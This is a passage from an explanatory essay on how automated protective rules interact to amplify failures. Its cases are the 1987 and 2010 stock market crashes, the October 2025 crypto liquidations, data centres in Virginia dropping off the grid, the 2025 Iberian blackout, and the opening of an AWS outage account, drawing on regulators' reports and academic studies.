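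After 2:00 the New York exchange's electronic order system was so overloaded that some arbitrageurs stopped using it. They also stopped buying futures, and the S&P 500 future fell to 20 points below the index. The Task Force thought that such a large gap frightened off people who might have bought shares. In the last hour and a quarter the Dow lost almost 300 points. Over the day the S&P 500 fell by about 20% and its future by 29%. Excluding the futures exchange's market makers, the ten largest sellers of futures accounted for about half of the day's volume. Selling was less concentrated in New York, where the fifteen largest sellers made up about 20%.

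Tuesday came close to showing what happens when one party stops responding, which is the comparison needed to identify an interaction failure. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the S&P 500 future, which prevented most of the insurers from selling. The Dow gained 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Trading in the future resumed just after 1:00, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The Task Force attributed both movements partly to the insurers' absence and return. But companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares, which the CFTC staff noted had reportedly contributed to the midday rise. Further announcements that afternoon helped the Dow finish 102 points up.

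### What the futures regulator's staff found

The CFTC staff were judging markets that their own agency regulated. They also had a reason to dislike the Brady Commission's conclusions, because the commission wanted a single agency, and suggested the Federal Reserve, to take charge of issues that affected both shares and futures. Still, their data agree closely with the commission's. The staff counted 32,700 futures contracts that institutions sold as hedges on 19 October, and the commission counted 34,500 sold by portfolio insurers. The staff reported their count as 20% of the day's volume, while the commission reported its count as more than 40%, mainly because it excluded floor dealers' trades from the volume.

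The staff had asked sixteen firms for the times of their trades, which allowed them to check whether the heaviest hedging coincided with the steepest falls. On the Monday it often did not:

| Time on 19 October | Contracts sold as hedges | Price of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00–11:30 | about 4,000, the day's highest | rising |
| 11:30–12:00 | about 1,600 | falling sharply |
| 12:00–12:30 | about 2,800 | recovering slightly |
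| 3:00–3:30 | about 1,000, the day's lowest | falling sharply |

This is good evidence against a fast loop in which each burst of hedging immediately drove the price down, but weaker evidence against a slower one. As Carlson explains, insurers ran their models only periodically and traded in batches, so heavy sales at 11:00 could have been a response to the plunge at the opening. Selling a thousand contracts at 3:00 could also push the price down more than selling four thousand at 11:00, because many of the arbitrageurs who normally bought them had left the market by 3:00.

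The figures for index arbitrage are harder to reconcile with the cascade theory. On Monday, arbitrageurs sold 37.5 million shares, about 6% of the volume on the New York Stock Exchange, compared with 13% on the previous Wednesday. Their sales dwindled after 2:00, just before the worst of the fall. In the first half-hour, a single group of mutual funds sold 17.5 million shares, nearly three times as many as the arbitrageurs. But portfolio insurers also sold almost 40 million shares directly, which brings the total for the two strategies to about 13% of volume.

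The CFTC staff also questioned whether arbitrageurs had any real gap between the two markets to exploit on Monday morning. They built a substitute index from shares that had traded almost continuously. At 10:00 the futures price was 10 to 12 points below the published index but almost level with the substitute. The staff thought it improbable that sophisticated brokers had sold heavily because of an illusion. Yet their own survey shows that arbitrageurs sold 13.7 million shares in the first hour, more than a third of their total for the day. A false reading can still trigger an automatic response, and these figures fit the Task Force's account of traders discovering their mistake.

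Interviews with fund managers showed that many portfolio insurers had not followed their models. One manager stopped selling futures at about noon on Monday because the price was too low, although the model still called for sales. A large pension fund dropped its programme after its adviser reached the exchange's limit on how many futures it could sell. Another fund switched from hedging against a fall to betting on a rise. These managers abandoned a rule once they saw how everyone else's sales had pushed down the price, which suggests that the rule had depended on a false assumption that sellers could find buyers.

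The staff took this as evidence against a mechanical chain of sales. It also means that people were limiting the selling. The Task Force estimated that the insurers' formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over those few days, far more than the insurers managed to sell. If every fund had followed its model, the loop gain would have been higher.

The staff's final objection was that prices did not recover after the selling stopped, as they should have if the programs had pushed them artificially low. On 26 October, when the survey recorded no index arbitrage, the Dow closed at 1,794, only 55 points above its close on Monday 19 October. By the end of the year it had regained about 200 points, which was 22% of its loss from 1 to 19 October, the period the staff used, but 40% of its loss on 19 October alone. Part of Monday's fall may therefore have been temporary. A lasting fall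 would not rule out a feedback loop either, because in Gennotte and Leland's model forced selling can push the market to a lower price that is itself stable.

### Investors who had no program

In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (1987), the economist Robert Shiller reports almost a thousand replies to questionnaires he sent to individual and institutional investors at the time. He found no news story or rumour from that Monday or the weekend before that could explain what they did. They were reacting mainly to the fall in prices. Formal portfolio insurance was only a small part of investors' plans to sell after a loss. A person who plans to sell if the market drops by 10% is following the same kind of rule as the pension fund's computer, and such people could have formed a feedback loop of their own. Surveys depend on people understanding and admitting their own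 motives, but these answers at least make it hard to attribute all the automatic selling to a few programs.

In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), the finance professor Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that all of them fell that month, most by more than 20%. Measured in local currencies, the US had one of the smallest declines, and countries where computers directed much of the trading did no worse than the others. American portfolio insurance cannot have been the only cause. London, for instance, had fallen by 10% before New York opened on Monday. But the worldwide fall does not show how much portfolio insurance added to the American one, and some of the selling abroad followed Monday's collapse in New York. Tokyo fell by only 2.5% before that collapse and by almost 15% afterwards.

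This evidence contradicts the strict form of the cascade theory. Arbitrage was weakest when prices fell fastest, and on Tuesday the future dropped by 27% in just over two hours while the New York exchange was restricting arbitrage. This suggests that arbitrageurs were supporting the price in Chicago even as they passed the selling on to New York. The Task Force had itself described arbitrage as a "transmission mechanism" for pressure that came from others. The evidence fits the Task Force's broader argument better. The insurers began Monday with a large backlog of sales triggered by earlier falls, and their trades made up a substantial part of the futures market. Other people had sold early because they expected those trades. But the records do not show how much of the fall this selling caused.

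In the Los Angeles Times article *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*, John Phelan, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed that 12 to 15 large investors had been "basically responsible" and hoped that they had learned from it. This seems harsh on the pension funds, which were trying to protect their members' savings, and several of which changed course when they saw the damage. It seems less harsh on the traders who sold ahead of them. If the Task Force was right about their motives, these traders had foreseen the portfolio insurers' sales and were counting on them, so a clearer view of what was coming would only have encouraged them to sell more.

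## Trading records from the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. The exchange where the fall began had a record of every trade, with the accounts on both sides and the time to the second, whereas regulators reconstructing the 1987 crash had to ask firms when they had traded.

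The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC, which regulates futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. They concluded that one large automated sale set off the fall in a nervous market, and that the responses of other automated traders deepened it. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the report that there was "no one culprit". Researchers have since argued over how much the sale and the fastest traders each contributed, and whether a man trading from London helped to bring the market down by deceiving other traders.

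### The E-mini and its fastest traders

The fall began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day.

A resting order offers to buy or sell at a stated price and waits. An aggressive order trades immediately with the best resting orders on the other side. The order book is the list of resting orders. Suppose it holds orders to buy 500 contracts at 1,100.00 and 500 more at 1,099.75, one step lower. An aggressive order to sell 700 would use up all the orders at the first price and some at the second, so the best price offered by buyers would fall by 0.25. If the book held only 50 contracts at each price, the same sale would use up the orders at fourteen prices. Anyone can see the quantities near the current price, but not who placed the orders.

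High-frequency traders use fast computers to buy and sell all day while holding very little at any moment. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) identifies sixteen such accounts among the more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that week. On the three days before the crash, these sixteen made up about a third of all trading, yet their combined holding never much exceeded 4,000 contracts. They had no duty to keep buying when others sold, because the E-mini has no official market makers.

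### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The day had begun with bad news about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%, and resting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the official summary and a New York Times article that named the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume. This time the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

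The early buyers were high-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs. As the arbitrageurs bought futures, they sold either individual shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 shares. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual limit, and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those four minutes the E-mini fell by about 3%, and the arbitrageurs' sales helped push SPY down by about the same amount.

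Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They traded largely with one another. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and by the end the order book held orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what it had held at the start of the day. At its lowest point, the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points (CNNMoney, 2010).

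At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders become active once the price reaches a set level, and Stop Logic takes effect when a chain of them would otherwise move the price beyond a permitted range. For the E-mini the range was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price. The price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the fall.

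Many individual shares hit their lowest prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused when prices moved beyond a preset limit, and people at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some firms returned with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Brokers who usually fill small customers' orders themselves sent those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few buyers left.

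Some of these orders met only stub quotes, token bids as low as one cent that dealers post because the rules require them to quote a price. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50 (Fox and colleagues, 2015, quoted in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. But such trades were rare. More than 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

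### How trading volume sped up the selling

The fund's program used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. If a high-frequency trader bought a contract from the program and resold it a few seconds later, the volume was two contracts, although there was still only one contract that needed a lasting buyer. Each further resale added to the volume, and the higher volume led the program to sell more a minute later.

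Suppose that all other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands h times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If the program sells S contracts in a minute, total volume is 10,000 + hS, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that. One extra sale therefore leads to 0.09h extra sales a minute later, so the loop gain is 0.09h.

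| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 2 | Sales in minute 5 | Eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 900 | 981 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 900 | 1,710 | 3,686 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 900 | 1,872 | 5,280 | no limit |

Every row has the same number of lasting buyers. In the last row, the program would speed up until it had sold everything. The fund had fixed the total at 75,000 contracts, so the loop could make the program sell sooner but not sell more.

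Volume could far exceed demand, as it did in the last seconds before the pause. If the 27,000 contracts all counted towards the market's volume, they alone would have required the program to sell about 2,400 more, while the high-frequency traders had added only about 200 to their holdings. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that the program did speed up as volume rose. Albert Kyle, one of the economists who studied the records, says in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this probably increased the program's temporary effect on the price.

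A crude estimate puts the gain at about 0.37, well below one. When the program is selling 9% of the volume, the gain, 0.09h, is also the share of all trading that consists of the program's own contracts passing from hand to hand. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014), an earlier version of the Kirilenko study, reports that long-term sellers sold about 94,000 contracts during the fall. The program sold about 35,000 of these, or 37%. Its contracts would also have made up 37% of all trading if traders passed on everybody's contracts equally often and all volume began with a long-term seller. A gain of 0.37 would have made the program sell about 1.6 times as fast as it would have done if its own contracts had added nothing to the volume. The gain may have been much higher in the final seconds, but the estimate suggests that the loop sped up the sale considerably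 without running away.

### Why the rules looked reasonable

Each of the main automatic responses had an ordinary justification:

| Participant | Rule | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund company | Sell a fixed share of recent volume | Busy markets usually have more buyers, so a small share of the trading should disturb the price little |
| High-frequency traders | Resell soon after buying | A large holding can lose more in a falling market than many small trades earn |
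| Arbitrageurs | Buy the cheaper of futures and shares and sell the dearer | The difference is a profit whichever way the market goes |
| Dealers in shares | Pause when prices move beyond a set limit | The price may be an error, or the exchange may cancel one side of a trade and leave the firm exposed |
| Small investors | Sell if the price falls to a chosen level | This limits a loss without constant watching |

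The fund's rule is the hardest to defend. The fund used a common Barclays Capital program but chose the settings itself, and its earlier sale suggests that it knew of more careful ones. Officials could only guess that it was in a hurry because the trading day was nearly over. The company said it feared that the European crisis would spread to the United States. A seller with that fear might accept a worse price to finish before the close. It is unlikely to have wanted its sale to speed up because other traders were passing the same contracts around, so the rule rested partly on a false assumption about volume.

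The dealers who withdrew also lacked information. Several told regulators they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many prices were falling together. Many would presumably have stayed if they had known there was none. High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs would have had less reason to act differently if they had known more. A trader who could hold only 4,000 contracts would still want to resell after learning that 75,000 were about to be sold, perhaps more urgently, and others would bear most of the losses from a lower price.

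### Did the high-frequency traders behave differently?

Many people blamed the fastest traders for changing their behaviour during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by comparing how the same accounts traded before and during it. They classed an account as an intermediary if, from 3 to 5 May, it traded regularly but kept its holdings small relative to its volume, both during the day and at the end of it. They called the sixteen most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the other roughly 190 market makers. Because they grouped accounts by their behaviour on the earlier days, an account that traded unusually on 6 May stayed in its group, and the change could show up in that group's data.

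The researchers then described how each group usually traded by relating the change in its holdings each second to what it already held and to price movements during that second and the previous twenty. On the earlier days, for instance, the high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than when it stayed still, while the market makers sold about 14 more. The researchers then allowed every part of this description to differ during the fall and again during the recovery, and checked which differences were larger than chance would produce.

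During the fall, only one part of the high-frequency traders' trading pattern differed significantly from usual, and a joint test of all the differences found little evidence that the pattern had changed. The market makers' pattern did change. The high-frequency traders' holdings stayed within their usual range, even though long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts.

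A rule that had done no visible harm for three days therefore kept operating when sellers offered far more contracts than its users were willing to hold. This is consistent with an interaction failure, and it explains why Kyle thought the high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. If they had kept the 2,000 contracts they sold after 2:41, they would have offset only about 6% of the contracts the program sold before the pause.

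Their rule could still do harm through its timing. The 2014 version gives an example in which selling has left buy orders for only 100 contracts at the best price, 1,000.00. Fast traders sell to those buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy there and gain $1,250, and the price has moved slightly sooner than it otherwise would. On ordinary days high-frequency traders did 34% of all aggressive selling, but 55% of the aggressive selling in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. Such chances come more often in a falling market. Slower market makers, who tend to be left holding contracts when the price moves, may then demand a bigger discount or leave, which makes the price move even faster. The researchers could not measure this second loop because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results came out.

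The test also can't support a claim as strong as "did not change". The fall lasted 808 seconds, and the test might miss a modest change in a noisy pattern over so short a time. The 2014 version reports "significant changes" in another measure. On 6 May the high-frequency traders' share of those last 100 contracts before a price drop fell from 55% to 39%, while the share of a mixed group that included arbitrageurs rose from 21% to 34%. The 2017 version calls the high-frequency traders' behaviour on the two sets of days qualitatively similar. Either description counts against the idea that they became unusually aggressive, because their share fell.

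These findings also do not give independent support to the official account, because the researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and the regulators drew on their early results. The records are confidential, so the researchers thought it unlikely that others would ever check their work. An unchanged rule also does not prove that a loop caused most of the damage, because a single sale too large for a thin market would leave everybody else's rule unchanged too. However, Kyle and Obizhaeva found that prices in two flash crashes fell further than the quantities sold would predict, which is one reason to look for a cause beyond the size of the sales.

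### Broken arbitrage between markets

Arbitrageurs normally connect a large E-mini seller in Chicago with buyers in other markets by buying the E-mini and selling SPY or shares there. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in the E-mini order book. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue in another study called *The Flash Crash* (2019) that such a breakdown may have contributed to the fall.

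Their evidence is that prices for the same thing diverged between markets before the crash. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that these gaps became abnormally wide seconds before the steep fall, both between the E-mini and SPY and among the exchanges that traded the 31 worst-hit shares. The price of shares in the manufacturer 3M on one exchange, BATS, moved well away from prices on the others just before the shares plunged. INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of Yueshen's business school, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This ordering is harder to explain if the gaps were only a by-product of the crash. But the same trouble could have driven away both arbitrageurs and ordinary buyers, and would have reached some shares earlier than others. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

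This is consistent with the official account, in which arbitrageurs carried the fall from Chicago into shares, if arbitrage worked for most of the fall and then weakened. Firms told the regulators that they were buying the E-mini and selling other products throughout the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the group containing the arbitrageurs made up most of the difference between what long-term sellers sold and what long-term buyers bought. The regulators' staffs thought that by the last 15 seconds prices might have been moving too fast for arbitrageurs to keep buying enough. On this reading, as in 1987, arbitrage would have spread the selling to other markets while supporting the price in Chicago, and its weakening would have hurt the Chicago market most.

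### How much depended on the large seller

The market-data company Nanex disputed the fund's role, arguing that the fund's program never placed an aggressive order. If so, the program waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down itself. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had trading data from Waddell & Reed, found that half the firm's orders were limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The market orders contradict Nanex's claim that the program never sold aggressively, but the even split doesn't show how much of the selling was aggressive at each moment.

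A better reason for doubt comes from the recovery. By the time of the pause the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. It then sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Other long-term investors were selling heavily too, as the totals in the 2014 version show:

| | Fall, 2:32 to 2:45 | Recovery, 2:45 to 3:08 |
|---|---|---|
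| Net sales by long-term sellers | 83,599 | 110,177 |
| Net purchases by long-term buyers | 49,665 | 110,369 |
| Change in the E-mini's price | −5.1% | +6.4% |

The sellers sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, but buying changed more. The program therefore cannot have brought down the price by its size alone, and other investors accounted for more than half of the net selling even during the fall. Yet long-term buyers who arrive in the sixth minute cannot buy from someone selling in the first. The same 75,000 contracts spread over five hours would have amounted to 250 a minute, and the buyers who arrived after 2:45 might have bought them as they were offered.

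Aldrich and colleagues, who examined every recorded order in the E-mini to the millisecond, support the official account on this point. They consider the nervous market, the size of the sale and the way the fund carried it out sufficient to explain the crash. In their simulation, a sale of this sort can cause a crash without any news. This shows that the explanation is possible, but they accept that other models could also fit the records.

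### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

In 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing". They alleged that he had placed large numbers of orders to sell E-minis slightly above the current price, intending to cancel them before anyone accepted them. Other traders who saw the orders in the book would think that many people wanted to sell. If they lowered their prices in response, the spoofer could profit from the movement. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea established that he had deceived other traders, but not what effect his orders had on the market on 6 May.

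The government's experts argued that a large imbalance of orders significantly affects later prices, even when those orders are far from the current price. Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim using the complete order book from several days. They confirmed that sell orders had built up far from the current price in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with Sarao's alleged method. But they found little or no relationship between such orders and later prices, and any detectable effect was minuscule over the relevant period.

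His orders are therefore unlikely to account directly for more than a small part of a 5% fall. He was also not selling the contracts himself, since the purpose of spoofing is to avoid selling. But an average over several days may understate the effect in a market that is already short of buyers. If some programs were set to withdraw when distant sell orders appeared, Sarao could have helped to thin out the order book before the fund began to sell. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can rule this out afterwards, because outsiders do not know what the programs were monitoring. They do think he could not have foreseen the result, which affects how much he is to blame.

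Even if the government were right about the size of his effect, the crash would not be a simple case of manipulation, because a small trader's false orders could bring down a market of this size only through the way many other programs responded to them.

### Trigger, amplifiers and background

The thin order book at 2:30 is the best-established part of the account, because the exchange recorded the orders. A thin book makes a market fragile without starting a fall. Why it was thin is less certain. News from Europe is the obvious reason, but Sarao may also have contributed.

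Waddell & Reed's large sale is the most likely trigger. Its size, method and starting time are on record, and the regulators found only two other sales as large on a single day in the previous year. But the price did not begin its steepest fall until nine or ten minutes after the selling program started, and by then many others were selling too. The records cannot show whether the market would have crashed without the sale.

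The trading records show high-frequency traders passing contracts among themselves and the selling program speeding up, both of which amplified the fall. Dealers also amplified it by withdrawing from individual shares, but the evidence for their withdrawal comes more from what firms told regulators in interviews. We don't know how many percentage points each response added to the fall.

The five-second pause comes closest to a test of all the amplifiers together. It stopped all trading in the E-mini and gave buyers time to place orders. When trading resumed, the price rose, even though the program was still selling and the day's news was no better. If bad news or the sale itself had been holding the price down, it should have kept falling, so the pause is good evidence that the last part of the fall came from traders' responses to one another.

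A rival explanation for the turn is that traders might have stopped buying because they distrusted their data, then returned once labels on late trades explained the discrepancies. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some SPY trades began to reach the public data feed late at about the time the crash began, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system marked these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues called their observation preliminary, and the CFTC and SEC staffs did not think that data delays were the main cause. Because the relabelling came shortly after the pause, the effects of the two cannot be separated using the price alone. The price also cannot show which trader's response mattered most, because the pause interrupted all of them together.

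## Incident reports from crypto markets, power grids and cloud computing

Investigators of the 2010 crash had to infer most traders' rules from their trades. Exchanges, power companies and cloud providers often publish their rules or describe them after an incident, which makes it easier to check whether each rule worked as designed. In four incidents between July 2024 and October 2025, protective rules may have combined to cause trouble. Crypto exchanges closed customers' losing positions, data centres in Virginia switched to backup power, Spanish generators disconnected from the grid, and programs at Amazon updated a list of network addresses.

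### Forced sales in the crypto crash of October 2025

Crypto traders can bet on the price of bitcoin through perpetual futures, which follow the coin's price and never expire. A customer with $1,000 might hold a position worth $10,000, so a 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000. The exchange might have to bear any further loss, so it closes the position automatically when the customer's collateral runs low. Exchanges rely on this rule to stay solvent, as Chitra explains in *Autodeleveraging* (2025). But closing a bet on a rising price means selling, which can lower the price enough to force the closure of other customers' positions, as in a margin spiral.

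On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Crypto prices fell steeply for about half an hour and then partly recovered. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, a record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

The true total is probably higher. Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu (2026), in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, point out that exchanges report only one or two forced closures per second, so the count misses most when closures come fastest. Hyperliquid, an exchange with complete records, accounted for half the reported total but only 5% of open positions before the crash. The paper calls the $19 billion "direct losses", whereas Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) describes it as the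 size of the positions. If it is the size of the positions, customers who had put up a tenth of that sum would have had $1.9 billion of their own money at stake.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses Hyperliquid's public records to estimate the loop gain directly. In the half-hour from 20:50 UTC, each 1% fall in bitcoin forced about $59 million of sales on Hyperliquid's order book, and sales of that size lowered the price by about 0.2%. The gain was therefore about 0.2, enough to enlarge a fall by a quarter. Comparing the $644 million of forced sales in that half-hour with the $733 million over nearly sixteen hours gives a gain of about 0.12. On these figures, the loop within Hyperliquid explains little of the crash.

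Hyperliquid's backstop may have kept the gain lower by taking over failing positions without selling them on the order book. It absorbed 63% of the forced bitcoin sales after 20:50, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute, 21:19. If those sales had reached the order book and moved the price as much per dollar as the others did, the gain would have been about 0.5 and falls would have doubled in size. Other customers also bore part of the cost. Across 75 coins, Hyperliquid settled about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging, an emergency rule that closes profitable traders' positions against losing ones (*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, 2026).

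Forced sales on other exchanges also push down the bitcoin price that Hyperliquid's customers face. Garcia Seuma accepts that the gain across the whole market could have been larger. His companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), explains that this is hard to check because Binance, the largest exchange, has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations.

Some people blamed Binance. Its systems were overloaded during the crash, so some customers couldn't close positions, and three tokens that customers had posted as collateral fell far below their prices elsewhere. One of them, USDe, normally trades at $1 but fell to $0.65. ForkLog, a crypto news site, relays an unproven claim that attackers caused the drop by selling $90 million of USDe, knowing that Binance valued it using its own order book.

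The timing makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Binance says the market hit bottom at 21:20 or 21:21 and the tokens fell severely after 21:36 (The Block, *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, 2025). That order of events clearly suits Binance, but Hyperliquid's public records support it, since 88% of the forced bitcoin sales there came within thirty minutes of 20:50. Binance's faults still added to the damage. Binance later estimated that about a quarter of liquidations came after its token prices had begun to go wrong (Cryptonewz, 2026).

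### Data centres that left the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage power line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Many such faults are temporary, so the line's controls briefly disconnect it and then reconnect it, which usually restores service without a site visit. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. The controls made three attempts at each end. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 0.07 seconds.

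*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how nearby data centres responded to voltage dips. They switch to backup power because a disturbance could stop their computers or cooling equipment. Some also count the dips and, after three in a minute, stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them manually. In *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025), NERC staff call this "3 strikes you're out".

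The third dip came sixteen seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Neither the reconnection rule nor the counting rule would have caused this loss alone. The six dips came in pairs, and the first two were half a second apart because both ends of the line reconnected at once. If the controls had waited more than a minute between pairs, the six dips would not have set off a counter that needed three in a minute.

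The incident did no serious harm. Demand suddenly dropped below supply, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7% above normal before operators brought it down. There was no feedback loop, because the line would have made its three attempts whatever the data centres did. The data centres' responses were correlated because many had the same kind of counter.

A feedback loop did appear two years later. On 22 July 2026, after another line fault in Northern Virginia, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid voltage, which led data centres using a further 1,099 MW to switch as well. These figures are preliminary ones from PJM, the regional grid operator, which puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW. The second wave was about 0.37 times the size of the first, and a gain below 1 is consistent with a disturbance that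 dies out. The grid again had no serious reliability problems.

The data centres' settings suit their owners, even though Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. A data centre with working backup power loses little by leaving the grid, and staying connected might put expensive equipment at risk. Its owner would probably keep the rule after learning that all the neighbours had the same one, so the problem is mostly an externality of how the settings interact, rather than a poor choice of settings. NERC (2026) has found that crypto mines also cut their demand after voltage dips.

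### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel convened under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and found no single cause.

To protect its equipment, a generator disconnects when the voltage goes above a set limit. But many generators also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When such a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power. The lines also carry less electricity, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. The voltage therefore rises further, bringing the remaining generators closer to their own limits.

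The trouble began that morning when Spanish and French operators damped oscillations in the grid by changing how power flowed. This also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Spanish operators had earlier disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the oscillations had made the voltage too low. By 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

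ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

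The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The three early losses grew in size, as we would expect with a gain above one, but we can't reliably estimate the gain from them because smaller generators, including household solar panels, were also disconnecting and other causes were raising the voltage. An emergency plan then cut off customers automatically. Cutting off customers helps when a grid has too little power, but it does not correct high voltage, and some of the disconnected equipment may have been absorbing reactive power.

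The main rival explanation is that Spain controlled its voltage badly. Spain's grid could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators started to disconnect. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose. Some conventional plants also failed to provide the voltage control that the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables, and that the government rejected those doubts. The panel's evidence points to voltage control at both renewable and conventional plants, so it gives little support to blaming renewables as such.

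Poor voltage control can explain why the gain was high without explaining how the failure spread across two countries in half a minute. The panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A generator that disconnected at its required limit worked as designed, but one that disconnected at a voltage it should have tolerated was faulty, so the more of the lost power that came from wrongly set generators, the weaker the case for a pure interaction failure. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to "many interacting factors", which is compatible with both faulty generators and a pure interaction failure. The panel was not supposed to assign liability, so its refusal to name one culprit is little evidence about who was at fault.

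### Amazon's missing addresses

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a series of failures in the Northern Virginia region that began on the night of 19 October 2025 and lasted fourteen and a half hours.

DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Because the addresses changed often, a program called the Planner regularly made new lists of them, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. Amazon ran several copies so that updates would continue if one failed. Before starting, an Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use. After finishing, it deleted much older lists.

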